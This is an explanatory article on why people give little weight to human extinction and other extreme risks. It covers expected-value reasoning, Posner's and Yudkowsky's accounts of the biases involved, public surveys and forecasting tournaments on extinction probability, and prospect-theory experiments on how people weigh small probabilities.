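# Why people give too little weight to human extinction and other extreme risks

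## What does it mean to give an extreme risk too little weight?

People give a risk too little weight when it counts for less in their judgments and choices than its probability and consequences warrant. Since the early 2000s, a small number of psychologists, economists and philosophers have argued that people do this with the largest risks, those that could kill everyone. Many people say that human extinction is possible, bad and preventable, yet they rank preventing it below ordinary public problems, and governments spend little on it. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much weight the risk deserves.

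Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. A catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who could rebuild. Even a plague that killed nine in ten people would leave about 820 million alive, roughly the world's population in the mid-1700s.

Writers disagree about what counts as an extreme risk. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), "global catastrophic risk" has no precise definition. Some writers set the threshold at 10 million deaths and others at a tenth of the world's population. "Existential risk" is broader than extinction, since it also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The American judge Richard Posner used "catastrophe" even more loosely in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book that started much of the discussion. In *The Big One* (2007), a long review of that book, Parson found that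 Posner's catastrophes ranged from a 20 percent loss of world output to the destruction of the planet. Parson would set the threshold at the end of advanced civilization, and cares less whether "the remaining hungry bands" survive it.

### Probability times loss

The usual standard is expected value, which you calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 each year. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 820,000 expected deaths a year. The chance of surviving a hundred such years is 0.9999^100, or about 99 percent, so the chance of extinction within the century is about 1 percent.

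Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year would amount to about 800,000 expected deaths a year. That is about two-thirds of the roughly 1.2 million people who die in road crashes worldwide each year, by the World Health Organization's estimate.

Road deaths happen every year, whereas the 820,000 is an average. In nearly every year the toll would be zero, and in one year it would be everyone. Even on the roads, people have trouble seeing how small risks add up if they consider each trip separately. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff points out in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005) that perhaps one car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, while about one American in a hundred dies in traffic.

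Posner did the same calculation for tsunamis in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, the average is 2,500 deaths a year. Posner thought that figure alone justified sirens, telephone warnings and lessons for coastal residents, if they could reduce the toll substantially at moderate cost.

The 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, though, and the number of expected deaths changes in proportion to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. That means fewer than 9,500 expected deaths a year. The philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the risk from engineered pathogens is 1 in 30 over the coming century. That is roughly 1 in 3,000 a year, or about 2.7 million expected deaths annually. Other researchers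 who have studied this threat think the chance that it causes full extinction is extremely low.

Expected value is also only one possible benchmark. The astronomer Martin Rees, in the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, treats it as the ordinary prudence of buying insurance. A risk-averse planner would give a huge loss more than proportional weight. Someone who cares about people not yet born would say that 8.2 billion deaths understates the loss from extinction. But some philosophers think a small enough probability deserves no weight.

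The size of an expected loss also doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it. As Parson observes, if no available measure can lower a risk, the right budget for lowering it is zero, however terrible the outcome. If a cheap measure would remove the risk entirely, the right budget is what that measure costs. A government can therefore spend little on a risk without having misjudged it, so low spending is weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears.

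Many people who warn about artificial intelligence would reject the framing of this example because they don't think the probability is low. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many leading AI researchers disagree about the probability and consider such an outcome highly unlikely. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the expected toll is 820 million deaths, and nobody needs a special theory of tiny probabilities to see that this matters.

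### Where the weight goes missing

Between a real risk and a decision about it, weight can drop out at five points.

A person may give an extreme risk too little weight by never considering it. Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, sort risks by whether they have happened before and whether anyone has them in mind. They use "virgin risk" for a danger that has neither happened nor crossed anyone's mind. Extinction is presumably a virgin risk for most people on most days. It becomes a contemplated risk when somebody raises it, but it can never become an experienced one. Someone who has not considered extinction has no estimate of its probability, rather than a mistaken one.

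Someone who does consider the risk may underestimate its probability, putting it at 1 in 1,000,000 when the evidence supports 1 in 10,000. This is a factual error, and only evidence about the world can show it. If 1 in 1,000,000 is correct, that person has not given the risk too little weight.

The loss may feel too small. A person can believe that 8.2 billion people would die and react hardly more strongly than they would to the deaths of 8 million.

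A risk's probability may have too little influence on a person's choice. Psychologists call this influence the decision weight, and it can differ from the probability itself. A person might sincerely estimate the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and then act as if it could never happen.

People may also rank extinction below other issues when they set priorities. Someone can estimate the risk correctly, feel the size of the loss, and still put wages and hospitals first, perhaps because those problems are already here or because there seems to be no way to prevent extinction. Officials can also give it low priority, for reasons that have more to do with their jobs than with their beliefs.

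Expected value is probability multiplied by the size of the outcome, so underestimating both compounds the error. If a person's probability is ten times too low and their sense of the loss is also ten times too small, they will treat 820,000 expected deaths as if they were 8,200, though neither error looks outlandish by itself. Errors can also offset each other. Someone who overestimates the probability but underestimates the scale may make roughly the right choice for bad reasons.

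How to persuade someone also depends on which of these has happened. Better evidence about the probability will do little to persuade someone who already accepts the figure but ranks the issue twentieth in importance.

### Posner and Yudkowsky

Posner's book covers four dangers: asteroid impact, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. In the second chapter, *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, he complains that these dangers receive less attention than the federal deficit, drug addiction or same-sex marriage, and looks for cultural, psychological and economic causes.

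Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, sets out several reasons why people give extreme risks too little weight. Science has done people so much good that they are eager to dismiss its dangers. Most people also understand little science; Posner cites a finding that only a third of American adults know what a molecule is. Doomsayers have also been wrong before, and "After enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention." Posner's example is the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned on television in January 1991 that burning oil fields in the Gulf War could have effects like those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which brought a year without a summer. Fischhoff adds that people find it hard to take an event seriously when it has no historical frequency, which is the reason Posner seems to rely on most. Posner concludes only that "human mental capacity is limited" and that attention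 needs something to trigger it, not that people are stupid.

Accounts of Posner's book conflict on how fiction affects people's sense of risk. WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), the page for a radio interview with Posner, says science fiction lulls people because the disasters in it so often fail to materialize. Stone reports nearly the reverse, that novels and films sometimes make the danger seem greater than it is. Both effects could be real, but they call for opposite corrections.

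All this is weak evidence for a psychological theory. Posner ran no experiments and borrowed from a field that was not his own. Fischhoff, who works in that field, found that Posner's conclusions often did not match the research, and that Posner tended to give equal weight to sources of very different quality. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz criticized Posner's numbers as well, describing him in The New York Review of Books (2005) as estimating danger by "sheer postulation".

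In one of the book's calculations, Posner comes close to the neglect he criticizes. As Parson reconstructs it, Posner values the loss from an asteroid strike that kills everyone at $600 trillion. He counts 6 billion people, doubles that number to account for future lives that would never be lived, and values each life at $50,000. That figure is very low because he cut the usual value of a life a hundredfold for any risk of death below one in a million, partly on the ground that people ignore risks so small. A smaller strike that kills 1.5 billion people is more likely than one in a million, so he values each of those lives at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion. The death of a quarter of humanity therefore counts as a loss five times as large as the death of everyone. Parson finds none of the reasons for the cut persuasive.

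Parson is still convinced that the four risks get less attention than they deserve. Fischhoff is less sure that anyone could know. If nobody can say how big these risks are, how can anyone tell whether society is doing too little about some and too much about others? This seems to be the hardest question for the literature. It is less of a problem for asteroids, whose frequency astronomers can estimate, than for bioterrorism.

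Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a chapter in the same volume as Posner's tsunami example, starts instead from experiments on heuristics, mental shortcuts that give a quick judgment without weighing all the evidence. These shortcuts often work well, but they also lead to predictable errors, which are called biases. Yudkowsky discusses about ten, including availability (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind), hindsight bias, confirmation bias, overconfidence, indifference to the number of victims, and bystanders' reluctance to act.

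The evidence here is much better than Posner's. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the answers to factual questions, such as total US egg production. The correct answer fell outside 42.6 percent of the ranges, when it should have fallen outside about 2 percent. In another experiment, smoke seeped under the door of a room where people were waiting. 75 percent of those who were alone went to report it, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two confederates of the experimenter who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about extinction may likewise be checking whether others are reacting.

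But almost none of these experiments was about extinction. They concern egg production, smoke, floods and bank tellers, and Yudkowsky infers that their results apply to the end of humanity. When he discusses extinction directly, he relies on his own observation that people who would never hurt a child will hear of a threat to the species and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He explains this by suggesting that very large death tolls fall into a "separate magisterium", a compartment of the mind for myth and film. The conjecture is interesting, but in 2008 no experiment supported it.

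The biases don't all lead people to underestimate risks. Participants in one study overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, and their errors tracked newspaper coverage. This seems to suggest that people will fear unusual disasters too much. Yudkowsky reaches the opposite conclusion about extinction, because no one has an example of it to recall and people on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible.

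People can also err in either direction when they judge combinations of events. Professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States than a separate group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The first event is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. A vivid, detailed story about how the world ends may therefore seem more probable than it is. Yet extinction could happen in many ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 52 percent.

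Yudkowsky also warned readers against using the list of biases to dismiss opposing arguments. A person who has learned the names of the biases can find one that seems to fit any uncomfortable idea. Showing that people have psychological reasons to ignore asteroids is not evidence of how often asteroids hit, and estimating that rate requires astronomy.

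## How likely do people think human extinction is, and how high do they rank it?

The simplest explanation for why people neglect extinction is that they think it is extremely improbable. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China.

| Date | Participants | What they did |
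|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 185 Americans | Estimated the chance of extinction and said how high it would have to be for prevention to come first |
| January 2023 | 1,000 Americans | City experiment: some first considered a threat to a city of one million |
| February 2023 | 143 people in China | Answered the main questions from July 2022, in Mandarin |
| March 2023 | 568 Americans | Training experiment: some first learned to calculate expected value |
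| March 2024 | 251 Americans | Estimated the chance of extinction and ranked eight issues |

The participants came from Prolific and Lucid, two services that recruit people for online surveys, so they may not be typical of either country.

### Estimates and rankings

In 2024, the researchers asked participants for their own estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, of the chance that humanity would go extinct in the next 100 years, "such that no human being will ever live anymore". The median American answer was 5 percent, the same as in 2022. The median Chinese answer was 15 percent, but the samples were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. In all three surveys, about three-quarters of participants put the risk at 1 percent or more. The means were between 15 and 23 percent, much higher than the medians, because a minority of participants gave very large figures.

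A 5 percent chance of extinction over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the risk used in the earlier comparison with road deaths. That is roughly 4.1 million expected deaths a year, more than three times the number from road crashes. Judging by the stated estimate, the typical participant did not think extinction was too unlikely to matter.

About two-thirds of participants said that human extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. In the 2022 survey, 92.4 percent said that humanity could lower the risk at least slightly. Participants in 2024 thought governments had the most power to do this and ordinary citizens the least.

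How much priority people gave to prevention depended on the question. In 2022, 62.7 percent agreed that lowering the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought the world spent 2 percent of its income on this and should spend 11 percent. Two percent of world income is more than $2 trillion a year, which must be far more than the world spends on preventing extinction. Some people may neglect the problem because they assume somebody is already paying to solve it, though the researchers didn't test this.

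In 2024, participants ranked eight issues from most to least important. Healthcare came first, with an average rank of 2.63, followed by poverty (2.84), education (3.45), homelessness (4.18), and law and order (5.05). Preventing extinction came sixth, at 5.32, ahead of only transportation (5.86) and car crashes (6.67).

Participants disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue on the list. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, compared with about 2.29 if everyone had ranked the issues at random. This suggests two groups, with some people ranking extinction at or near the top, more ranking it at or near the bottom, and perhaps very few ranking it sixth.

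An earlier survey found much stronger support. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans how important it was to fund work to prevent extinction, compared with other government spending, such as schools and health care. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores favored preventing extinction. People seem to rate preventing extinction highly when they compare it with government spending in general, and lower when they have to rank it against homelessness.

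### How likely would extinction have to be?

Coleman and colleagues also asked participants how likely extinction this century would need to be to make its prevention the very highest priority for governments and society. They call the answer the required likelihood. The median was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. The required likelihood was higher than the participant's own estimate of the risk for 71.4 percent of the Americans and 64.3 percent of the Chinese.

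Taken literally, a required likelihood of 30 percent means that something else should take priority over a 29 percent chance that everyone dies, or almost 2.4 billion expected deaths. The researchers say it is unclear why people require such a high likelihood.

People who said that preventing human extinction should be the top priority may not have meant it literally. In the same 2022 survey, 62.7 percent agreed that it should be, but 71.4 percent gave figures implying that extinction was not yet likely enough to justify that ranking. Those percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 34 percent of participants contradicted themselves.

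In the city experiment, the researchers tried to get people to prioritize reducing extinction risk at a lower probability. One group first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be for reducing it to be society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone on Earth. A control group answered only the second question. The researchers expected that people who had just thought about a million deaths would see how much worse extinction would be.

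Considering the city first had some of the intended effect. The median required likelihood for extinction was 9.5 percent in the group that did so and 20 percent in the control group. The difference would be much larger if people strictly followed expected value. The world has about 8,200 times as many people as the city, so someone who required a 50 percent chance for the city would require about 0.006 percent for humanity.

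All the participants then compared preventing extinction with five other issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. They used a scale from −3 (strongly favoring the other issue) to +3 (strongly favoring preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the city group, a difference that could be due to chance. People who required only half the likelihood gave extinction about the same priority.

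This is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The city question raised the share of people whose own estimate of the likelihood was at least as high as the one they required from 24.9 to 37.3 percent, or by about one participant in eight. If each of those extra people had moved a full point toward preventing extinction, the average would have risen by only 0.12, which is too small a change for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

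The training experiment tested whether people neglect extinction because nobody has taught them to multiply a probability by a loss. One group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning this calculation, which gives the expected value. In one example, a volcano was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people, so preparing for an eruption was worth the cost. In this group, 85.4 percent got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told the group to apply expected value to the remaining questions.

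The training did not change their priorities. On the same scale from −3 to +3, the average was −0.68 in the control group and −0.69 in the trained group. The median required likelihood was 22 percent without training and 20 percent with it, a difference that could also be chance. But the median estimate of the risk was 12 percent without training and 5 percent with it. As a result, 77.0 percent of the trained group thought extinction was not likely enough to come first, compared with 60.9 percent of the control group, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

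The trained participants thought extinction was less than half as likely, but they cared just as much about preventing it. If priorities depended only on probability, they would have cared less. This counts against, but doesn't refute, the claim that people neglect extinction because they think it is improbable, since two effects may have canceled out. Learning about expected value could have made people take a given risk more seriously, while their lower estimates made them take it less seriously.

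An older survey also found only a weak link between probability and priority. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a July 2018 survey of 395 Americans by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes finding the most effective ways to do good. People who thought extinction more likely also wanted the government to give it more priority, but the correlation was only about 0.18, which means that differences in estimated probability account for about 3 percent of the variation in priority. However, the probability estimates are very noisy, and noise weakens any correlation.

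### Are people's priorities fixed?

Coleman and colleagues offer three explanations for the result of the training experiment. Participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction. They may already have been reasoning roughly as the lesson taught, so it added nothing. Or their priorities may be relatively fixed and depend little on their beliefs about probability.

Priorities differed so much between two similar control groups that it is hard to accept they are fixed, as the researchers seem inclined to think. The control group favored preventing extinction by 0.54 points in the city experiment but favored the other issues by 0.68 points in the training experiment. That gap of 1.22 points is about twelve times the difference that the city question made. Both groups were Americans from Prolific, who compared extinction with the same five issues on the same scale, two months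 apart. Perhaps participants in the city experiment cared more about extinction because they had just imagined a danger that would certainly kill everyone if it happened.

The rankings may also reflect beliefs the researchers measured only roughly or not at all. Some participants may care more about relieving suffering now than about protecting the future. Others may agree that humanity could lower the risk but doubt that anyone knows how, or expect any reduction to be tiny. Some may think extinction is inevitable sooner or later. People with any of these views could rank healthcare above extinction without underestimating its probability.

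### Five percent or 1 in 15 million?

All of this assumes that people who say 5 percent mean 5 percent. That number looks reasonable because it is close to experts' estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Experts on global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 and 9 percent.

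The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, between the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said his first thought about the survey was that the institute could have asked random people on the internet instead of experts.

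The institute then questioned members of the same sample again, but first showed them the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

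Five percent is 750,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. A 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 implies 410 million expected deaths, compared with about 550 for a 1 in 15 million chance.

It is hard to say why the answers fell so far, because the institute changed two things at once. Participants gave odds instead of percentages, and they saw examples of very rare events. Percentages may lead people to pick numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes 1 in 10 million may lead them to pick numbers in the millions. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds.

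The examples seem to have affected participants' answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in a follow-up, when the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several participants gave the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was about as unlikely as anything could be. People can also give high probabilities to risks that don't worry them much. Karger mentioned Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her about extinction from AI, she said she was optimistic, then put the chance at perhaps 15 percent.

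The odds may not reflect what people really thought, because 1 in 15 million is hard to believe as a considered estimate. It works out to about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. If the risk stayed that low, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, roughly twice as long as animals have existed.

Still, the low answer means that people may neglect extinction because they think it is improbable after all. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues count against this explanation only if people believe the probability is around 5 percent. If the typical person believes it is closer to 1 in 15 million, the expected toll is about seven deaths a year, and it makes sense to rank extinction below homelessness. Most people probably have no definite number in mind. They feel that extinction is unlikely, and the form of the question determines whether they answer 5 percent or 1 in 15 million.

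The same thing may have happened in the training experiment. Participants practiced on unlikely disasters before estimating the risk of extinction, which could have made smaller numbers seem natural. If so, their lower estimates may not mean that they became less worried.

Earlier surveys had produced very different answers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes several 2017 surveys in which the researcher Spencer Greenberg asked Americans about extinction within 50 years. Two of them used the same wording and had more than 200 participants each, but the median was 1 percent in one and 0.00001 percent in the other. Greenberg's participants chose from 18 options, six of them below 1 percent. In a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in four countries, Randle and Eckersley offered nothing lower than 1 in 100, which they labeled "No chance, almost no chance". Of their respondents, 24 percent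 put the chance of extinction within a century at 50 percent or more.

In the 2018 survey, participants typed a percentage into a box. Their median estimates were 1 percent for the next 50 years, 5 percent for 100 years and 20 percent for 500 years. For the 100-year question, 20 percent of people typed 0, while only 4 percent typed anything between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 would have to type 0.01, which hardly anybody does, so many of the zeros may be small risks that people rounded down.

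Participants in that survey were still fairly confident in their 100-year estimates. Their median confidence was 65 out of 100, and the most common answer was 100. Yet 49 of them volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

### How good are the experts' numbers?

Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the way the question is asked may affect them less. But when Rodriguez and Harris interviewed Karger in 2024, the institute had not yet tested the version that gives examples of rare events on either group.

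Their estimates have other weaknesses. Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that the tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, so the figures include some disasters with survivors. The experts were also volunteers willing to spend months on the project, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists worry about extinction. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning.

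The medians are also from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, and most of them did not want to change their forecasts. By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), both groups had underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

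Experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The typical member of the public sample scored only about as well as someone in the bottom 3 percent of the tournament, which is a reason not to read much into how close the public's estimate of 5 percent is to the experts' 6 percent. But participants' accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction risk, so it doesn't show whether 1 percent or 6 percent is closer to the truth.

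### What do people have in mind?

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. After weighting the responses to match the population, they estimated that 58 percent of British adults would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, 25 percent asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9 percent AI. The survey can't show how likely people thought any of these were.

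Coleman and colleagues gave participants a list of eight issues that included "human extinction" but not climate change or nuclear weapons, which are already political issues. Someone who cares a lot about climate change could show it only by ranking "human extinction" higher, and might not have made the connection. The researchers note that asking about a single cause of extinction might produce different answers.

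Some people may also be thinking of something other than extinction. In a survey of 1,409 Americans by Matthew Billet and colleagues, nearly a third said the world will end within their lifetime, according to the University of British Columbia's research summary, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extinction within a century, unless many of them expect an end of the world that some people survive. Many religious traditions describe such an end.

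Opinion about some of these dangers may have changed since the surveys, which date from 2024 or earlier. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

Even in the older surveys, more people named AI when it was on a list than when they had to think of it themselves. When the polling company YouGov offered people in Britain a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17 percent chose AI, nearly twice the share that Elsey and Moss found without a list. The difference is more striking because YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen fewer causes each. Elsey and Moss suggest that AI may not occur to people until somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out because they think it would look silly.

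## Do people overweight or underweight small probabilities?

Prospect theory, the best-known theory of how people make decisions about risk, predicts that they give small probabilities too much weight. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 to explain why people's choices depart from expected value. It can explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance, even though both cost more than they pay out on average. If the theory applies to extinction, it predicts that people will worry about extinction too much rather than too little.

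### Odds on paper

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) measured how 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford weighed small probabilities. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 1 percent chance of losing $200, and a series of sure losses to compare with it. The researchers used the student's choices to work out which sure loss seemed as bad as the gamble. The expected loss from this gamble is $2, but the median answer was $3. When the possible loss was $400, the expected loss was $4 and the median answer was $14. For losses with a probability of 10 percent or less, 80 percent of the answers were larger than the expected loss. Only three students tended to give smaller answers.

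The researchers fitted the choices with a formula for the decision weight:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its decision weight, and δ controls how far the two differ. If δ is 1, they are equal. For losses, the median student's δ was 0.69. For a 1 percent chance, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which raised to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.0397, so a 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4 percent.

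In prospect theory, people who give a loss a weight of 4 percent will pay less than 4 percent of it to avoid the gamble, because a loss twice as large feels slightly less than twice as bad. With that adjustment, the formula predicts that the students would give up about $5 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $200, and about $10 to avoid the same chance of losing $400. Their actual answers were $3 and $14. The formula correctly predicts that they would give up more than the expected losses of $2 and $4, but it gets the amounts only roughly right.

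The overweighting shrinks as the probability rises, and eventually turns into underweighting. A 5 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of 11 percent, a 30 percent chance gets 33 percent, and a 50 percent chance gets 45 percent. The median American in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent. By this formula, that person would act as if the chance were more than twice as high.

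At much lower probabilities, the formula gives very large weights relative to the probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance gets a weight of 0.17 percent, 17 times its probability, and a 1 in 15 million chance gets about 170 times its probability. There is little reason to believe these figures, because Tversky and Kahneman considered the formula a reasonably good approximation between 5 and 95 percent, and the students never saw a probability below 1 percent. The students were also paid $25 to choose between sums of no more than $400.

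In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky were more careful about very small probabilities. They wrote that people have trouble comprehending such probabilities, so "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". The later formula implies that everyone exaggerates a 1 in 10,000 chance. The 1979 remark allows one person to treat that chance as zero while another treats it as 1 in 100, and it leaves open which response is more common.

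### Odds learned by experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) suggest that the same risk can influence people differently depending on whether they read about it or learn about it from experience. Their example is the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. In the early 2000s, parents who looked it up could read that about one child in 14,000 had seizures after receiving it. Their doctors knew the same figure, but few had ever seen such a case.

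They tested the idea on 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money. In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, since it loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the sure loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had clicked the buttons.

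The same thing happened with prizes. When students read the odds, 64 percent preferred a 2.5 percent chance of winning 32 points to a 25 percent chance of winning 3 points. Among students who learned the odds by clicking, only 12 percent did. Each of these percentages comes from 25 students, but the difference went in the predicted direction in all six problems.

One reason is that the students didn't click much, with a median of 15 clicks per problem, or about seven for each button. In 78 percent of cases, a student saw the rare result less often than its probability would predict. Small samples tend to make rare events look rarer than they are. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a deck in which one card in ten is a losing card, about 392 of them will see it once or never, while 323 will see it three times or more.

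The effect is stronger for rarer events. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance per trial has a 95 percent chance of not appearing in 50 trials (0.999^50). If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, someone who lives to 80 has a 99 percent chance of never seeing it. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98 percent probability and loses $1,000 with 2 percent probability. It loses $10.20 on average, but an investor has an even chance of making money 34 times in a row.

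But someone who has clicked a button seven times and never seen the loss may not be underweighting it, because they don't know it can happen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this objection to Fox and Hadar, who argued in 2006 that people choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them by clicking because the clicks give them unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino think this is only part of the explanation.

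*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) partly supports both sides. It combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability would predict. The review also found signs that people weighted probabilities differently when they had to choose between a risky option and a safe one, which is roughly the choice people face when deciding whether to pay for prevention.

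Outside the laboratory, people often get a description of a risk first and experience with it afterward. When experimenters state the odds and then let people play many rounds, the description quickly loses its influence. People offered a choice between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 tend to take the sure loss at first, but within five rounds they prefer the gamble. A warning of extinction may lose its influence in much the same way after someone lives through a few ordinary years.

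### Insurance and fear

People don't seem to overweight all small probabilities. In 1977, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues reported experiments in which people could insure themselves against losses in a game. Some losses were likely but small, and others were unlikely but large. The expected loss was always the same, and so was the premium. People bought more insurance against the likely small losses, whereas prospect theory suggests that they should have been keenest to insure against the unlikely large ones.

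Slovic's group suggested that people don't worry at all about a risk if its probability is below some threshold. If so, the way a risk is stated could greatly affect whether people worry about it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year might fall below the threshold while a 1 percent chance over a century falls above it, although the two risks are about the same.

In a 1993 study, the psychologist Gary McClelland and colleagues had participants bid for insurance against a loss. When the chance of the loss was very small, the bids split into two groups, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than the expected loss.

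This fits Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 remark, and it shows how an average can mislead. If half the participants bid nothing and half bid five times the expected loss, the average bid is two and a half times the expected loss. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that people overweight small probabilities, even though half the participants ignored the risk.

People behave similarly with real floods. Yudkowsky reports that they turn down flood insurance even when government subsidies make it cost far less than the average payout. But they may have other reasons, such as distrusting insurers, lacking the money, or expecting the government to help after a flood.

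Ignoring a tiny risk also may not be a mistake. A person faces thousands of one-in-a-million dangers and can't look into them all, so it is sensible to ignore those below some threshold of probability. But this reasoning works because each of these dangers is minor for the world as a whole and people recover from most of them, so it is much weaker for a danger that would kill everyone at once.

Other experiments seem to show that people can be too afraid of small risks. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. For a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10. The probability affected people's answers much less when the risk was pain than when it was losing money.

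When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. One version put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in a million, but the amounts differed by much less than a factor of ten.

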